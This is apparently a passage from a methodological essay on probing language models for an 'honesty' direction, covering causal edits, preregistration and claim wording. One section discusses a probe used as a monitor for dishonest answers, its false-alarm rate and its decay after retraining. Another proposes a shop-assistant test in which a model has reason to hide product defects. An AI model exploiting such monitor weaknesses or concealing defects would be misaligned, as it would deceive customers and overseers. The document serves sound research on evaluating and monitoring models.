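Setting t to a typical "dishonest" value shows what the model does when an honest context looks dishonest at that layer. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared such edits with removal. It scored each method on completeness C (how fully it changed the target property) and selectivity S (how little it changed another property), combined as 2CS / (C + S). A method that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so it scores zero.

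They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should match "boy", not "keys". No method was reliable in every layer, but edits were far more reliable than removal. They tested only two older removal methods, not the class-average method, so this finding doesn't contradict the later results from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

Canby and colleagues measured both qualities with separate probes, which also have weaknesses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a setting designed to favour the right concept, a probe gave some weight to other features. An edit along that probe's direction will change those features too.

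In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and most features responded to only one of these. Yet steering the best feature for one concept often changed several others. In the honesty example, researchers should therefore also measure answer length, politeness, refusals and general accuracy. If an edit makes the model incoherent, they can't infer anything about honesty from a drop in honest answers.

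*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* gives another reason not to infer from a probe that the model uses the concept. For each prompt, it traced which features produced the probe's score and which produced the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in a toxicity probe's trace lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next token's trace changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8.

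This separation is partly a result of how the researchers chose the features. They excluded any feature that the tracing method linked to the next token from the first group, so removing that group was likely to have little effect on the token. The features common to both traces are more relevant to whether the model uses the concept. For a truthfulness probe, removing them lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of prompts. The score and the output therefore seem to depend on many of the same features for the concept closest to honesty. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe hardly changed its score, so that test can't separate the two groups. A change in one token is a crude measure of honesty, which usually depends on a whole answer.

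In the example, fine-tuning rewarded the model for using the direction to output the words "honest" and "dishonest". If an edit at layer 20 changes that output, it probably shows only that the fine-tuning worked. In a better test, the model would write its own answers in a setting where the honesty fine-tuning didn't reward it for using the direction, perhaps as a shop assistant whose instructions give it a reason to hide a product's defects.

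If the developers also rewarded honest answers, they may have trained the model to use the direction. A successful edit would still show that the model uses it, but not that it would have learned to without the reward. A failed edit is harder to interpret because the network may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Fix the details and test once

Researchers should then fix the layer (or the rule for choosing it), the measure, the passing score, the number of examples and the instructions for the judge. They can develop all of these on one part of the data, using nested cross-validation if data are limited, but they should not use the final test set for this.

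The passing score should depend on the baseline. If a classifier that only counts words reaches 74% on the honesty data, researchers might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy on the earlier checkpoint to be above 80%. With 200 test answers, the probe would have to score about 85%, so a probe with a true accuracy of 85% would fail about half the time. With 1,000 answers, a score of 82.4% would be enough, and the same probe would pass about 99% of the time.

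Some recent studies work this way. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in language models' mathematics. For each model, it first committed a short document to git, which records every version of a file. The document fixed the data split, the layers, the method for finding a direction, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each. The study used the held-out data once and reported the predictions that failed.

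*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a paper on networks that learn about fluids, made it harder for the researchers to fit their analysis to the test data by accident. In the later studies, software kept the test data sealed unless they had committed their analysis plan and left it unmodified. They amended the plan for the first study seven minutes after committing it, following two brief trial runs but before any evaluation, and disclosed the change. A corrected plan can still be credible if readers can see what changed and when.

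Some tests produce no valid result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that language models keep or lose during pretraining, lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. In the honesty example, the test would be unscoreable if the edit turned the answers into gibberish. The researchers also set aside three random seeds for a later replication and have not looked at their results.

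Registering an analysis plan is most persuasive when the result contradicts the prediction. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and found the reverse. Because the researchers had published the frozen plan and its history, readers can check that they didn't choose the analysis to get a surprising result.

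A plan recorded privately is weaker evidence than one recorded publicly. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of software around a language model, gives a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan but acknowledges that only its own private repository records the time. The fingerprint can show that a copy matches the registered file, but not when the file was written. Depositing the plan in a public registry solves this with little effort.

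### Word the conclusion to match

Suppose the tests on the honesty model are now complete. The table gives a weak and a sound wording for each claim.

| Claim | Weak wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | "The model represents honesty." | "After training on these labels, a linear probe at layer 20 predicts them with 96% accuracy on new questions." |
| Emergence | "A sense of honesty emerges in the model." | "Just before the honesty fine-tuning, a new probe scored 78%, below the 80% we had set as a pass." |
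| Use | "The model consults its honesty before it answers." | "Editing this direction cut honest answers in the shop test from 81% to 58%. Equal edits along ten unrelated directions cut them by at most 4 points." |
| Meaning | "We found the model's honesty direction." | "The probe flagged 70% of honest mistakes as dishonest, so it mostly detects incorrect answers." |

The sound wordings are longer because they include the comparison, which a reader needs to judge the number. They also show that some claims can hold while others fail. The concept is decodable and the model uses the direction, but the emergence claim missed its pass mark, and "honesty" was the wrong name. A fair headline would be "Model uses a trained correctness signal when answering customers".

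The 78% score doesn't show that the earlier model had no notion of correctness, since it is above the 74% for word counts and another layer or a nonlinear probe might do better. Even a score of 90% wouldn't have shown that the concept formed without supervision, because the record includes the earlier helpfulness ratings. With either score, it would be accurate to say "before the honesty fine-tuning" but not "without supervision".

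### When supervision is no objection

Developers often want to know whether their training worked, and for that purpose it makes sense to probe for the distinction that the training labels define. A rise in probe accuracy from 78% to 96% is good evidence that the fine-tuning made that distinction easier to read. Developers should also test kinds of question that the training left out, and check the model's behaviour if they meant to change it.

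Supervision is also useful for locating a known concept. Mueller and colleagues found that probes generally recovered their four concepts much better than sparse autoencoders did, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. They recommend supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. A developer choosing a layer to edit can follow this advice regardless of how the concept got there, as long as the edit then passes a separate test.

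Ravichander and colleagues note that probing can show what information is available for later uses, however the model came to encode it. The clearest case is a probe used as a monitor. If it catches dishonest answers in deployment, the people who rely on it don't need to know how the model came to encode the information. They need to know how accurate the probe is on new answers like the ones it will face, with dishonest answers as rare as they will be in deployment. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are dishonest, and the monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 95 dishonest answers and 495 honest ones, so only 16% of its alarms will be right. Describing the monitor only as "95% accurate" would mislead its developers, although they may find that many false alarms acceptable if a person reviews each one.

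A monitor's measured accuracy also becomes outdated, so developers should measure it again whenever they retrain the model or its users change, especially if they have used the probe's score as a reward.

### What the plan costs

Retraining the language model is the largest expense, but researchers can often avoid it by first running the tests that don't require it, such as training a new probe on an earlier checkpoint. If that probe misses the pass mark, as it did in the example, the emergence claim has failed its test. Only a pass would justify training models without the labels, and that training could start from the last checkpoint before the labels were introduced. Researchers who have neither the checkpoints nor the budget can leave emergence out of the paper and still test whether the model uses the concept.

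Preregistration takes time and limits researchers' freedom somewhat. *Reproducibility* (2025), on AI research and governance, cites evidence that preregistration can lengthen projects and increase researchers' stress, although researchers generally recommend it.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have questioned the value of preregistering experiments on language models. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they see little benefit in registering it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that low cost makes selective reporting worse, because researchers can try many versions and report one. To illustrate, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

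If the only choice was which layer's probe to report, a new test set takes little work and removes the inflation in the reported score, whether or not anyone registered a plan. New data can't correct for a choice between definitions, judges or types of edit, because each option may give a stable but different answer. A written plan is most useful for those choices.

Preregistration can't stop someone from exploring in private and then registering the version that worked. Vaccaro's proposed template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This relies on their honesty, but it means that anyone who leaves out earlier attempts is making a false statement. The template also allows plans in stages, with rules such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

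A more serious worry is that registration will discourage exploration, which is how researchers notice most unexpected features. Vaccaro proposes labeling exploratory results as such and confirming the interesting ones in a separate registered study. That seems right for interpretability, where new data are usually easy to get. Someone browsing features can do so without a plan, as long as they set aside some unseen examples for later.

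### Who has adopted these practices

The registered studies above are individual efforts, and no interpretability venue appears to require preregistration. *Reproducibility* reported in 2025 that AI venues in general did not require it. The closest example is in a neighbouring field, where a workshop on representation learning at a computer-vision conference, ECCV (2026), announced that it would review short research proposals and score them regardless of what the experiments later found.

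Interpretability researchers have put more effort into checking results after publication. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a challenge that invited people to retest published findings with stronger baselines, other datasets and ablations, and it encouraged negative results. Retesting can expose a weak comparison, but it can't recover analyses that the original researchers tried and didn't report.

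Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to go further and develop shared guidelines on a public platform where researchers can post replications and criticisms at any time. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose minimal requirements that can change as researchers learn more, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

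The honesty model illustrates that warning. The developers' probe could pass the checks that Lan and colleagues give as examples, which include testing on held-out data, comparing with random models and scrambled labels, and following a probe with a causal intervention. The claim that honesty had emerged in the model would still be unsupported.
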